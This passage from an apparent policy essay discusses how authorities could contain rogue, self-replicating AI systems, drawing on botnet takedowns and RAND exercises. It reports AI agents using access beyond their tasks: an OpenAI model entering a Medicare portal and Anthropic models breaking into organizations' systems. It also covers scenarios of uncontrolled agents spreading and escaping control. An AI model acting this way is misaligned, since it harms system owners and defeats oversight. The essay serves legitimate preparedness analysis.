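| About 17,000 actions by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Under two days |
| One replication in the Palisade Research test | 30 to 60 minutes |

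The first three rows overstate how long police would need in an emergency, because investigators were also trying to identify suspects and sometimes kept watching a gang to learn more. They might have moved faster if delay had threatened many lives, but they would still have had to get into the servers and learn how the malware communicated.

The four days for Qakbot are a better guide to what police can do once they have access and a tested program. If every copy of an AI system replicated once a day, one copy would become 16 in four days. Police and hosting companies could probably deal with 16 servers if they knew where the servers were.

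Renewing a warrant can also be quick. The FBI applied for its fourth Emotet warrant within a month of the start of the operation.

### How long Australia waited to hear

On June 18, 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria and had trouble finding the figures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it ran commands and retrieved non-public internal files. OpenAI says the model did not access individual records.

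This may not have been a hack. The Record found that the portal had allowed guest access since 2025, so the model may have used it partly as intended. Guest access would not explain all the commands OpenAI described, and neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs.

The delays are better documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, gives these dates:

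- By August 12, almost eight weeks after the incident, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of past tests and training.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- On September 11, staff read the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On September 15, they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
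- The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI therefore took about four weeks to report something it already knew, seven times as long as the FBI took to get from a signed warrant to uninstalling Qakbot. The nine days inside the government were also longer than the FBI took. Discovery took the longest, so a strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay.

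In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. Waiting is reasonable when writing a report, but a warning needs to go out sooner. The email was also wrong or incomplete about credentials. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the company later said the model had retrieved some. This mattered because an agency that knows its credentials are exposed can change them immediately.

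Victims can't be relied on to notice a break-in. Cohen and colleagues report that, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, and that two of the three had not detected it. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

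The Medicare case was not an emergency, and by September police had nothing left to take down. But a system that kept spreading would have had 84 days to do so before its developer told the Australian government.

### What officials wanted in RAND's exercise

In October 2025, the American research organization RAND published *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of an exercise about a much worse incident. The exercise had four two-hour runs with 50 participants in total, who played senior officials advising the US president. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly researchers.

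In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would see it as an act of war and want to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If an AI system had done it, they would want China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. They therefore wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly, and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

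In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down selected systems rather than everything, but they doubted the government could do this. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate with all the companies involved. They also wanted a prearranged channel to China and rules for engaging an AI system that was acting on its own. One group pointed out that ordinary communications might no longer be trustworthy.

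The exercise shows what experienced officials think they lack. Several items on their list, such as contacts at companies and plans for targeted shutdowns, resemble what police already assemble before a botnet takedown. The participants' pessimism partly reflects the organizers' choice of a scenario in which the agents had already spread widely, and the exercise can't show which responses would work.

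The Hugging Face case supports their concern about tracing an attack. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI did not identify them as its own until days later. Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the attack with commercial AI models, because their safety filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the processing of the attack records.

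### Nuclear pulses and a switched-off internet

A month after its report on the exercise, RAND published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer, who co-wrote the earlier report, considers three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself if an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. He finds serious problems with all of them.

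The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Buildings would still protect much of the equipment inside. For example, a metal-sided building without windows cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength. The pulse could also cripple the power grid, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

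The second option is to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to switch off the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system, because nine of the twelve organizations that run them are based there and the others are in allied countries. But an AI system could use stored records or connect directly to IP addresses, as Emotet and Qakbot did. Interfering with the routes that carry internet traffic would require control of large network companies, most of them probably abroad. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and it would also cut off internet access for the people trying to remove it.

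The third option is to release other AI programs against the uncontrolled system. Some would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power, while others would search for the system and delete it. Vermeer considers these relatively more promising but highly speculative. A program independent enough to defeat the first system might itself escape control. These programs would have an advantage because governments could give them entire data centers, while the uncontrolled system would have to steal its computing power.

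He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, and says they are probably a critical part of any strategy. The weakness of the global options doesn't prove that local ones would work, but it makes them more valuable, because a government can use local measures early. If police wrongly suspend 50 servers, the hosts can turn them back on. No government could sensibly set off a nuclear weapon because of 50 suspicious servers, and by the time the threat was clear enough to justify one, the AI system might have spread too far for any of the global options to stop it.

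### What authorities could prepare

Before the Emotet and Qakbot takedowns, police had broken into the gangs' systems. They can't break into an AI system that doesn't exist yet, but they could arrange in advance to get access through the companies likely to see it first. Developers have the records of what their agents did, and hosting companies can find and suspend servers. Developers, hosting companies and the police each need a contact who answers at night and has authority to act.

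Investigators could also build and test tools, most usefully ones that recognize the files of widely available models and preserve a copy as evidence before a host shuts the server down. A general uninstaller is less realistic, because agents can install themselves differently on each machine. Investigators also need AI models that won't refuse to analyze an attack. Hugging Face lacked such models when it needed them.

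Prosecutors could draft warrant applications for hijacked servers and orders for hosting companies in advance, leaving blanks for the facts. Drafting them would reveal legal gaps in time to ask lawmakers to close them. Governments could also agree beforehand on which changes to computers on their territory they would accept. None of this requires knowing which AI system will cause trouble, and much of it would also help against ordinary botnets.

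### Would standing powers invite abuse?

Critics can object that emergency powers rarely stay confined to emergencies. A government could interpret "danger" broadly to close an AI service that its opponents rely on or to punish an uncooperative developer. If the order is secret and names no suspect, there may be no defendant to contest it. A shutdown switch built into millions of products would also be a risk, because hackers or the AI system itself could attack it. Participants in two of the RAND runs raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed such switches.

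One argument for legislating in advance is that governments will act in an emergency whether or not they have prepared, as German prosecutors did against Emotet by combining older powers. Lawmakers who set limits in calm conditions will probably choose better ones than officials improvising during an attack. But this argument depends on the limits holding, and governments can loosen them after the first frightening incident.

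Much of the preparation also gives the state no new power. A draft warrant has no effect until a judge signs it, and a list of telephone numbers doesn't let police enter anyone's computer. The objection is weak against these measures, but much stronger against a power to ban a computer system without a judge's approval, and stronger still against compulsory shutdown switches.

The Emotet warrant is a partial model for new powers because it was short and narrowly drawn. A law for AI emergencies could add a deadline for telling the owner, compensation for wrongful shutdowns and a review by someone independent of the police. The review matters most, because a judge who approves an urgent request usually hears only the government's side and can't know how the operation will turn out.
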